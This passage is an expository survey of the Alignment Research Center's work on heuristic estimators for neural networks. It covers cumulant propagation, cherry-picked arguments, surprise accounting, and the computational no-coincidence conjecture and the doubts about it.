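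A proof that used only the means and variances of $a$ and $b$ could guarantee only that the average output lies between 0 and 0.584. If the two units were always equal, the output would always be 0. If they moved in opposite directions as much as their variances allow, $a-b$ would have a standard deviation of 1.168, and the average of its positive part could be at most half of that. Since $b$ is never negative, $a-b$ never exceeds $a$, which lowers the upper limit to 0.399. The covariance helps a proof much less than it helps the estimate. It fixes the variance of $a-b$ at 1, but on its own this would still allow any average output above 0 and up to 0.5. The heuristic calculation gives a single number because it also assumes a normal distribution, which happens to be correct here.

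### Cumulants

The assumption is usually only approximately right. Suppose we change the output to $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. The sum $a+b$ equals $|X|$, whose distribution is lopsided, with many small values and a long tail of large ones. Means and covariances do not capture this asymmetry.

Cumulants do. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second cumulant of two quantities is their covariance. The third cumulant of three quantities with means $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$ is

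$$\kappa(X,Y,Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big]$$

This is the part of $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$ that the means and covariances leave unexplained. It is zero if one of the quantities is independent of the other two, and for jointly normal quantities all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. Treating values as normal therefore amounts to presuming that they have no relations beyond those between pairs. With third cumulants and a standard correction for asymmetry, the estimates for the two networks are as follows:

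| What one tracks | $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0 | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.329 | 0.238 |
| Covariance as well | 0.399 | 0.153 |
| Third cumulants as well | 0.399 | 0.165 |
| True average | 0.399 | 0.167 |

Cumulant propagation, as Christiano and colleagues define it, computes the cumulants of each new value in a calculation from those of earlier values. Tracking them all soon becomes impractical, because a thousand neurons have about half a million covariances and more than 160 million third cumulants. An argument $\pi$ is therefore a list of the cumulants to track, and the method sets the rest to zero. A later section covers the results for wide networks with random weights, which are a more demanding test of this approach.

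The method meets every condition in the list except respect for proofs. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between $X$ and $Y$ and between $Y$ and $Z$. If nobody has listed the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, the method sets it to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2]=6-3.6-3.6+2\,\text{Cov}(X,Z)=-1.2$$

The average of a square cannot be negative. Assuming that $X$ and $Z$ are related only through $Y$ gives a better guess for the missing covariance, $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, and a result of 0.42. This kind of repair takes only moderately more computation for covariances, but Christiano and colleagues knew of none for higher cumulants that avoided an exponential amount. Replacing every negative result with zero would discard the information used to compute those results and break linearity.

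### Estimates that a new observation overturns

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far a revision can go. It says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any $n$ above 2. Treating "is a sum of two $n$th powers" and "is an $n$th power" as independent gives an expected number of solutions of roughly the sum of $1/a^{n-2}$ over all $a$. For fourth powers, Christiano and colleagues calculate a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Accounting for further relations changes this successively to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%, so none of these corrections matters much.

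For cubes, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly, so the estimate is that a solution almost certainly exists. The expected number of solutions with $a$ and $b$ up to a million is about three. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The actual reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

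Christiano and colleagues regard such a reversal as unusual. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$ has no solutions either, whereas the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution is

$$95800^4+217519^4+414560^4=422481^4$$

Presuming independence can also give the right answer about typical behaviour but the wrong one about rare events. In another of their examples, 15 billiard balls start on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. The exact joint distribution covers 60 numbers, the positions and velocities of all the balls. Treating the balls as independent reduces this to four numbers, the position and velocity of a single ball. The calculation then shows that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side,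 with a small bias towards the left that shrinks exponentially with time.

Occasionally, though, all 15 balls start out moving almost parallel to the centre line, each in its own lane. They never collide, and they stay on the left. The chance of this shrinks only in proportion to $1/t^{15}$, where $t$ is how long they must stay there, so eventually it accounts for most of the bias. Assuming independence leaves this case out, because it means every pair of balls has a fresh chance to collide at each moment. An estimate of how often a network fails catastrophically could go wrong in the same way, since failures that are rare enough may come mainly from a coincidence that the calculation ignores.

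### Cherry-picked arguments

A true observation can make an estimate worse, even when the reasoning contains no mistake. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be 1 or −1. With no other information, one estimates their sum as 0. After a proof that $A=1$, the estimate rises to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

Someone who selects the observations on purpose can distort an estimate far more. In the earlier example, an explanation of a network left out 1,000 small effects, each of which changes the lead of the right answer by 0.01. If 500 of them raise the lead on some input and 500 lower it, their total is 0. A developer who wants the network to look reliable could calculate only the 500 that raise it. Every calculation would be correct, but the estimated total would go from 0 to 5. Proofs can't be manipulated this way, because another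 valid proof can only narrow the range of possible values or leave it unchanged.

Christiano and colleagues show that an opponent doesn't always supply the missing observations in time, because one side may have more efficient arguments. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so the total is 0. Two debaters take turns revealing one term each, one to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. After 100 turns each, the estimate is $200-100=100$. It returns to 0 only when the debater lowering it has revealed the other 100 terms. In an infinite version of this example, the debate drives the estimate towards infinity although the true sum is finite. Proved upper and lower limits don't solve the problem either, because the estimate may swing between them forever.

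The remedy would be to consider how someone chose the arguments as well as what the arguments establish. If someone looked for the strongest case for reliability and found only these arguments, that is itself evidence. A heuristic estimator as defined here receives the arguments but no information about how they were chosen. One can also favour short arguments over long lists of calculations, which is part of the idea behind surprise accounting, discussed in the next section. That would help find good arguments but would not prevent bad ones from misleading the estimator.

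### Accepting good arguments and rejecting spurious ones

The main open problem of the 2022 paper is to find an estimator that accepts arguments like the one about twin primes and does not abandon them for bad reasons. Suppose that an informal argument convincingly puts some quantity $X$ at $\mu$. There should be a formal version $\pi$ of it such that

$$G(X\mid\Pi)\approx\mu\quad\text{for every set of arguments }\Pi\text{ that contains }\pi$$

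The set may include arguments that someone designed to mislead.

This requirement makes sense only where no legitimate argument could change the estimate much, and Christiano and colleagues suggest using cases where a large change would astonish experts. One such case involves SHA-256, a widely used hash function whose output has 256 bits. If the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, a random input gives all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. There are $2^{256}$ inputs of 256 bits, so the chance that at least one gives all zeros is about $1-1/e$, or 63%. A sound argument that raised the probability for a random input to $2^{-128}$ would be a major discovery in cryptography. If a contrived argument leads an estimator to make such a change, the argument is almost certainly spurious.

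Designers could make an estimator pass any fixed list of such tests by storing the answers in it, so Christiano and colleagues proposed keeping a private collection of further examples.

Loose rules for heuristic arguments easily allow spurious ones. Number theorists often use Harald Cramér's model, which treats the primes as a random set with the right density. The model needs corrections, such as the 32% correction for twin primes. If people could correct it by proving any property of the primes and then treating the primes as random in every other respect, they could reach any conclusion they wanted by choosing a sufficiently contrived property.

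The requirement also conflicts with the examples of cherry-picking, in which later arguments can always change the estimate. Christiano and colleagues hoped that this happens only with badly behaved quantities, and wrote that if it happened more widely, the whole project would be in question. Neural networks may have the same problem, because the errors that an explanation leaves out can form a long sum of apparently unrelated terms, and such sums make cherry-picking easy.

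### The principle of unpredictable errors

By 2024 it was clear that linearity and respect for proofs do not guarantee a sensible estimator. Eric Neyman had found an algorithm that satisfies both for circuits of logic gates, but uninformative arguments change its estimates. Christiano and colleagues looked for a further condition, starting from the informal principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If you expect your estimate to rise when you see the next argument, you should raise it now.

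Their most direct formal version is called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any smaller set $\Pi'$ contained in it,

$$G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=G(Y\mid\Pi')$$

In the example with square roots, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5. The best guess at that point about what the estimate will be after the second digit should also be 90.5. A related condition, error orthogonality, says that estimates from the available arguments should not help to predict the remaining error. For any sets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in $\Pi$,

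$$G\big((Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\cdot G(X\mid\Pi_1)\mid\Pi_2\big)=0$$

If this were not zero, one could improve the estimate of $Y$ by adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$.

Both conditions require the estimator to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognises questions of this form and returns the required answer, without making the estimator any better. The conditions also do little to specify what the estimator should return for simple quantities, which a designer needs to know.

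Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more concrete condition, which they call accuracy. They choose a probability distribution $D$ over problems and a predictor $X$, which is some number that one can easily compute for each problem. The estimator is accurate with respect to $X$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim D}\big[(Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\,X\big]=0$$

This means that adding a multiple of $X$ to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error over the problems. Suppose each problem is to find $2c_1+3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent normal numbers. The estimate $3c_2$ is right on average but not accurate with respect to $c_1$, since adding $2c_1$ would make it exact. Linear regression, the standard method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, always gives an estimate that is accurate with respect to each of them. This method seemed to offer a general way to combine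 arguments, and Christiano and colleagues tested it on two problems.

The first was to estimate the average product of several jointly normal quantities with mean 0. For four of them, the answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_1Z_2Z_3Z_4]=\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}+\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}+\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of $Z_i$ and $Z_j$. There is one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. With 20 quantities, there are already 654,729,075 terms. An argument can supply the sum of a large group of terms that happens to be easy to compute. To combine two such arguments by regression, one has to know how many terms they share, and Christiano and colleagues proved that finding this number can be as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle. Random sampling gives a good approximation, but it can take exponentially long when two groups are almost identical.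 They conjecture that no efficient method combines such arguments accurately in every case.

In the second problem, which is to estimate the permanent of a table, regression is easy but gives unreasonable answers. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by taking exactly one entry from each row and column. One estimate replaces each entry with the average of its row, another uses column averages, and a third uses the average of the whole table. For a 3-by-3 table with a 10 in one cell and zeros elsewhere, the permanent and the row and column estimates are all 0, while the whole-table estimate is $6\times(10/9)^3\approx8.2$. If $D$ consists of tables with independent normal entries, regression gives the whole-table estimate a weight of about −0.3, so the combined estimate is about −2.5, even though a table without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

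For such tables, a more natural combination is

$$\frac{\text{row estimate}\times\text{column estimate}}{\text{whole-table estimate}}$$

A sensible estimate starts from the whole-table estimate and applies one correction factor for the rows and another for the columns. It gives 0 in the example and can never be negative. But it isn't accurate in the formal sense over any natural distribution of tables that Christiano and colleagues know of, so the accuracy condition excludes it even though the condition admits an absurd estimate.

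They also objected that the choice of $D$ is arbitrary, because it is unclear which other networks to average over when judging an estimate about a single network. For these reasons they rejected accuracy as a formal version of the principle. They still believed in the principle but had no formal version that satisfied them.

### Proof and estimate for the same transformer

Researchers can build a heuristic estimator for a particular network without a general theory. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) designed one for transformers that output the largest of several numbers. The Alignment Research Center published it as a companion to the work on compact proofs by Gross and colleagues. That work guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.31% for networks that are actually 99.92% accurate.

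The two approaches measure slightly different things. Wu estimates soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and considers only inputs whose numbers are all different. With four numbers from 64, those make up 91% of the inputs. Gross and colleagues measure ordinary accuracy over all inputs, meaning how often the right answer gets the highest score. A network that always gave the right answer a probability of 60% would have a soft accuracy of 60% and an ordinary accuracy of 100%. However, a soft accuracy of $s$ implies an ordinary accuracy of at least $2s-1$ on the same inputs, so 99% would imply at least 98%. Wu also treats the estimator and its argument as one object, because he found separating them confusing in this setting. His work is therefore an estimate designed for one kind of network, and does not provide the general estimator that the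 theory calls for.

A rough calculation with the averages reported by Gross and colleagues shows how an estimate and a proof can err in different directions. Suppose each number got exactly 3.5 times as much attention as the number one smaller, an attended number raised its own score by exactly 22 points relative to the others, and the remaining terms were zero, as in mean propagation. On a hard input such as 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 would get about 54% of the attention and the three 49s together about 46%, so 50 would score about 1.7 points higher than 49. The largest number would also score highest on every other input, so the estimated accuracy would be 100%.

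That estimate is much closer to the true 99.92% than the proved 95.31% is, but it is useless for estimating the failure rate because it predicts no failures, while the real networks fail on about one input in 1,250. The guarantee allows up to 59 times as many failures as there really are, but it can't understate them. To predict any failures, a heuristic argument would have to include the variation around these averages, such as the irregular copying of the numbers up to about 6, and estimate how often that variation outweighs a narrow lead.

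## What counts as a full explanation and whether one always exists

A heuristic argument can give a nearly correct number and still miss something important, as the estimate of 100% did for the transformers that pick the largest number. A lucky guess may have no error, so the size of the error does not measure how much an explanation leaves out. Researchers at ARC therefore also score explanations by a method they call surprise accounting. They conjecture that any sufficiently unlikely behaviour has an explanation, and their confidence in heuristic arguments for neural networks is based partly on that conjecture.

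### Surprise accounting

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event of probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so one coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10. The Alignment Research Center scores an explanation by adding two such amounts:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

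The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that merely happens to be true. For example, stating that some part of a network has one of two equally likely forms adds 1 bit. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation, and an explanation is better when the two terms have a lower total.

These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. A proof's length and tightness have no common unit, however. The cubic proof about the transformers gave a tighter bound than the best sub-cubic one but took more computation, and there is no rule for deciding which is the better explanation. The terms here are both measured in bits, so they can be added, much as the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models, adds a penalty for extra parameters to a measure of how badly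 a model fits.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with 15 AND and OR gates. Each takes two true-or-false values. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both are true, and an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is. A NOT gate may flip any value before it enters one of these gates. The same eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half with seven gates each, and the last gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

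Without any explanation, we treat each output as a fair coin toss. The chance that all 256 outputs are TRUE is then $2^{-256}$, so the surprise is 256 bits, one for each case an exhaustive proof would check.

Now someone notices that the last gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the total falls to

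$$1+256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75}\approx107.25$$

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each place where a value enters a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs first enter, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate. In the later layers, either both places have one or neither does, and this includes the two values that enter the last gate. The pattern covers 15 pairs and uses 15 bits.

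Because of the NOT gates, the two halves start from exactly opposite values, a correlation of −1. If two corresponding gates are of different types, their outputs stay opposite. If they are of the same type, their outputs agree as often as not. With gate types still presumed random, the correlation halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the last gate. Two values that tend to be opposite are less often both false, so the chance of TRUE rises to $0.75+0.25\times0.125=0.78125$. The new total is

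$$16+256\log_2\frac{1}{0.78125}\approx107.17$$

The last observation is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws (for instance, "not ($a$ and $b$)" equals "(not $a$) or (not $b$)"), the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always true. Accounting for the seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits, and no surprise remains.

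| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but that isn't always the case. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

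The example assumes we know that the output is always TRUE. With a large network, we would have only test runs. Suppose we try 100 of the 256 inputs and all of them give TRUE. The four totals are then 100, 42.5, 51.6 and 23 bits. The full pattern still has the lowest total, and it implies that the 156 untried inputs also give TRUE. With fewer than about 50 runs, the OR gate alone would have a lower total, and the evidence would not yet justify the longer explanation.

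Those totals also suggest a practical difficulty in finding a full explanation. ARC hopes to give an explanation adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent to minimise total surprise while the network is still training. But noticing the NOT gates makes the score worse after 100 runs, and improves it by less than a tenth of a bit even after all 256. A search that accepted only clear improvements would stop at the OR gate and never reach the pattern that explains everything.

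### When an explanation is complete

ARC's stopping rule is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

A circuit of this shape is set by 45 yes-or-no choices: the type of each of its 15 gates and whether there is a NOT at each of 30 places. The full pattern fixes 23 of these choices and leaves 22 free, so a random circuit would fit it about once in eight million draws. Jacob Hilton, who devised the example, chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation, and joined them with an OR. His design accounts for the 23 fixed choices, and the other 22 are random.

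For a trained network, the corresponding quantity is how far training narrowed down the possible weights. This is hard to measure, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, so an explanation with more surprise than that must be incomplete. A complete explanation of a ten-weight network in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, had around 40 bits of surprise.

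By the same rule, a lookup table can sometimes count as a full explanation. If a network has memorised a list of arbitrary facts, there may be no explanation shorter than the list, in which case the list is good enough. A table of sums is not good enough for a network that has learned to add, because it has far more surprise than a description of the method.

### The choice of reference class

All these figures depend on which alternatives one considers and how likely one takes each to be. Noticing the OR gate took 1 bit because, in the example, AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely. If the last gate were equally likely to be any of the 16 gates with two inputs, noticing an OR would take 4 bits. If nine gates in ten were ORs, it would take 0.15 bits. One could also count the bits needed to single out one gate among 15, which adds almost 4 bits. The set of alternatives is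 called the reference class, and no rule determines which one is right.

The choice of reference class matters more for a neural network than for the circuit, where we know how Hilton made his choices. Random initial weights are one possible reference class, but training moves the weights far from any likely random draw. Someone could also make an incomplete explanation look finished by picking a convenient class. Hilton conceded that the choice is arbitrary, that this obstructs any formal definition of surprise accounting, and that the core problem was unresolved. He would like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use subjective ones that don't correspond to exact probabilities.

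Minimum description length is the statistical principle that the best model minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data when described using the model. This sum has the same form as total surprise, but Hilton points out that it serves a different purpose. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs as data, minimum description length would replace the circuit with a simpler one that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the circuit is fixed, and the aim is to explain why it behaves as it does. A simpler network with the same test results could not stand in for one that developers intend to deploy, since the two could behave differently on other inputs.

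### Coincidences that need a reason

A low-surprise explanation might not exist, because some circuits might output TRUE on every input for no reason. This seems unlikely for circuits of the shape in the example. There are only $2^{45}$ of them, and if each output were a coin toss, the expected number that always output TRUE would be $2^{45}\times2^{-256}=2^{-211}$, so any that do must have some reason other than chance.

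The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the general principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, he would expect someone to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. He infers that π is probably normal because nobody has seen any sign of a reason for it not to be.

Some strange patterns do have such reasons. Below a million, 39,322 primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and only 39,175 leave a remainder of 1. The first kind is ahead most of the time, a pattern known as Chebyshev's bias. Heuristically, the two remainders should be equally common when primes and their powers are counted together. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so slightly more of the primes themselves should leave a remainder of 3. Mathematicians had this explanation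 long before they could prove the bias, and their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Nobody can prove or refute a principle about "outrageous" coincidences and "reasons". Eric Neyman (2025) therefore proposed a precise version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that one can always run the circuit backwards. The circuit $C$ reads $3n$ bits and outputs $3n$ bits. The coincidence is a property $P(C)$:

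$$\text{no input that ends in }n\text{ zeros produces an output that ends in }n\text{ zeros}$$

To see how unlikely this is, treat the circuit as a random rearrangement of all strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}$$

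For $n=20$, around a million of the $1.1\times10^{12}$ relevant inputs should give such an output. The chance that none do is about $10^{-455{,}000}$. The design Neyman suggests, with 400 layers of 20 gates, allows fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ different circuits of this size, so if luck were the only cause, we would expect none of them to have the property.

Some circuits do have it. One that flips every bit turns $n$ zeros at the end into $n$ ones. The reason is plain from the gates, and Neyman's conjecture is that there is always such a reason and that a computer can check it. Formally, there is an algorithm $V$, called the verifier, which receives a circuit and a string of advice $\pi$, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

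1. For every circuit with the property $P$, there is some $\pi$ of polynomial length that makes $V$ accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

Polynomial means that the time and length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC suspects that advice only slightly longer than the circuit would be enough.

The verifier is weaker than a proof checker, since it may accept circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit passes its first $n$ bits through unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible structure. Only $2^n$ inputs matter, so the circuit has the property with probability $(1-2^{-n})^{2^n}$, or about 37%. The verifier cannot distinguish the circuits of this kind that have the property from those that don't. It must accept all that do, so evidence that the first $n$ bits are unchanged should be enough for it to accept. The second condition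 permits accepting them all because few random circuits leave bits unchanged.

If the 99% were raised to 100%, so that the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, including ARC's researchers, believe is false. ARC's researchers argue that exempting the last 1% makes the conjecture more plausible. A random string of a million bits will almost certainly contain between 49% and 51% ones, but some strings contain none. Similarly, the verifier can often reject a random circuit after quick checks, such as checking the proportions of its gates, and needs deeper analysis only for the few that look unusual.

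### How ARC arrived at this version

Earlier versions of the statement show why it is so specific. In the first, the coincidence was that an ordinary circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But in some natural distributions, most deep random circuits ignore their input, so a constant output is no coincidence. A verifier could also succeed by running the circuit on a few inputs, without learning anything about its structure. In the second version, the coincidence was that a circuit never outputs all zeros, which sampling cannot detect if all zeros would be rare anyway. Reversible circuits solve the first problem because they cannot ignore any part of their input.

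ARC's researchers had also tried settings simpler than circuits, according to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. In one, there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with a probability of 1%, so one expects about a million triangles. Well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence, and the researchers proved that any network with that many triangles has a short explanation, which a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of connections. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. The researchers concluded that these settings were too simple to test the idea, because they could not hide the kind of structure that a computer program can.

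There is little direct evidence for reversible circuits. Neyman reports that in experiments with small circuits, the ones with the property had an obvious structure that explained it. The conjecture is about whether this continues as circuits grow, and small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find.

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Glauber De Bona shows that, under a further assumption he considers plausible, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If the assumption holds, the exact figure of 99% matters less than it appears to. Refuting a stronger version would count against either the original conjecture or the assumption.

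### Reasons for doubt

Many theoretical computer scientists to whom ARC has described the conjecture think it is false. One argument against it is that Kurt Gödel showed some theorems have only extremely long proofs in a given system, and any fixed system for heuristic arguments may have a similar limitation. Stephen Wolfram similarly holds that many simple programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run them. If a small program runs for a very long time without stopping, there may be no explanation of why it does.

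Hilton answers that most facts of this sort are not surprising enough to need a reason. About a thousand programs can be specified with 10 bits, so something that happens 1% of the time should happen to about ten of them. The principle applies only when the probability of a coincidence is much smaller than one divided by the number of cases people could have picked from, which is why the property $P$ has a chance of $10^{-455{,}000}$ when there are at most $10^{70{,}000}$ circuits. He adds that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if $P$ turned out to be common among random circuits.

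The reply addresses ordinary coincidences but not the worry about blind spots. A circuit might have the property because of a structure so intricate that no verifier could recognise it without also accepting many random circuits. The estimate $e^{-2^n}$ makes it very unlikely that a circuit has the property by luck, but it doesn't limit how complicated such a structure could be.

Explanations can be larger than the systems they explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The rules take about 200 bits to state, but the only explanation for a correlation between distant cells might be the behaviour of one particular pattern of 250 cells. Circuits may be less vulnerable to this because a circuit needs separate gates for every step, so a long computation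 cannot have a short description.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, written after he left ARC, David Matolcsi (2025) similarly argued that some things in a neural network have no real explanation, and that ARC had no clear way to decide which things to explain. At the time, ARC's researchers imagined treating some logical facts as given, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. But the fact that a model tells the truth could then be treated as given too, and left unexplained.

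A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, taking only facts about the outside world as given. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find one explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state might need another $n$ bits of advice. Unimportant details without structure would need more computation but no advice. This position is easier to refute than the earlier one, as the researcher intended, because ARC could not excuse a failure on a purely computational problem by saying that the fact in question needs no explanation.

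### Random neural networks as a test case

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are very different from neural networks. Stating it directly for neural networks would require random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise, a striking pattern across many inputs might not be unusual.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this happens. They consider networks with normally distributed random weights, scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. If two inputs have correlation $k$ at one layer of a very wide network, their correlation at the next is

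$$c(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal numbers with correlation $k$. When $k=0$, the numerator is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2$. Unrelated inputs therefore stay unrelated only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]=0$$

They prove that, for a nonlinear activation function, this condition also determines the outcome for all other starting correlations, as long as no input is a multiple of another. Correlations shrink exponentially with depth if the mean is zero and approach a positive value otherwise.

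ReLU fails the test because its mean is 0.399. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, their correlation rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers and eventually approaches 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. If 0.399 is subtracted from the ReLU, the correlations are instead 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and they approach 0. Tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric about zero, passes without adjustment.

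Dunbar and Aaronson then state the conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. Each input is 1 or −1, so there are $2^n$ possible lists of inputs, and the coincidence is that none of these lists makes all the outputs negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

The statement as printed has a flaw. If outputs behave independently, each input makes all $n$ of them negative with probability $2^{-n}$. The expected number of such inputs among all $2^n$ is one, and about 37% of networks have none. A verifier cannot accept all the networks that have none and also reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first half of the outputs to be negative would fix this, because about $2^{n/2}$ inputs should then qualify by chance. The set of inputs also needs trimming, because it contains the opposite of every input. Since tanh is an odd function, opposite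 inputs always give opposite outputs, which is the kind of relation that the theorem excludes.

A harder problem is that the theorem relies on an approximation for wide networks and shows only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially with the network's width. For random reversible circuits, other researchers have proved that it shrinks exponentially. Dunbar and Aaronson note that networks may have to be exponentially wide to achieve the same. Until someone closes this gap, even the repaired property may be less rare in networks of practical size than the simple estimate suggests.

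### What a refutation would change

By early December 2026 nobody had published a proof or a refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture, which is weak evidence either way. ARC's researchers expect that a proof from the standard axioms of mathematics is impossible even if the conjecture is true, because the proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. A refutation is also difficult, because anyone who proved that a specific family of circuits has the property could give a verifier that proof as advice, so those circuits would not be a counterexample. Neyman replied that a refutation could still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

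Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model refuted a related ARC conjecture, which held that estimates deduced from structure can always beat sampling by a certain margin. They checked the counterexample in the proof language Lean and regard it as slight evidence against their deeper conjectures.

If the no-coincidence conjecture is false, then any verifier that recognises every circuit with the property also accepts more than 1% of random circuits, at least for some sizes. A heuristic estimator would have a corresponding weakness. For a circuit with $n=20$, it would predict about a million outputs that end in 20 zeros. If the true number was zero for a reason that no manageable advice could explain, the estimate would stay wrong however long people searched for structure. An estimate of a network's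 failure rate could likewise be close to zero when the true rate is dangerously high, so a thorough search that found no such structure would be much less reassuring.

Refuting the conjecture might do limited damage, since a few contrived circuits could refute it and training might never produce anything like them. The conjecture could also fail because of an oversight in the wording, as earlier versions did. Dunbar and Aaronson are more pessimistic. They think a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and that we should expect them inside AI models. The Alignment Research Center accepts that it might lose faith in explaining neural networks and turn to other research.

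Even if the conjecture is true, the advice may be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so that an efficient observer of the scrambled code learns only what the program does. The original program might explain the behaviour perfectly, but nobody could recover it from the scrambled version. ARC therefore hopes to watch a network throughout training and record structure as it forms, before anything can hide it.

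The form the advice should take is also unclear. A network with a rare property always has a shorter description than a typical one, because one can state the property and give the network's position in a list of all networks that share it. Unpacking that description could take longer than the age of the universe, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for descriptions that a computer can unpack quickly. For AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, the shortest description might be a program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed. The advice could be that short program followed by a series of longer programs that take less time to run. In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC wrote that its researchers did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

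## Estimating a network's behaviour more cheaply than by sampling

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has judged its methods by comparing them with sampling. Given the same amount of computation, an estimate deduced from a network's weights should be at least as accurate as one made by averaging test runs.

Sampling is hard to beat because its error does not depend on how complicated the network is. If single outputs typically differ from their average by $\sigma$, the average of $N$ runs is typically off by $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, whether the network has ten weights or a trillion. Deduction, by contrast, usually gets harder as a network gets more complicated.

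### The matching sampling principle

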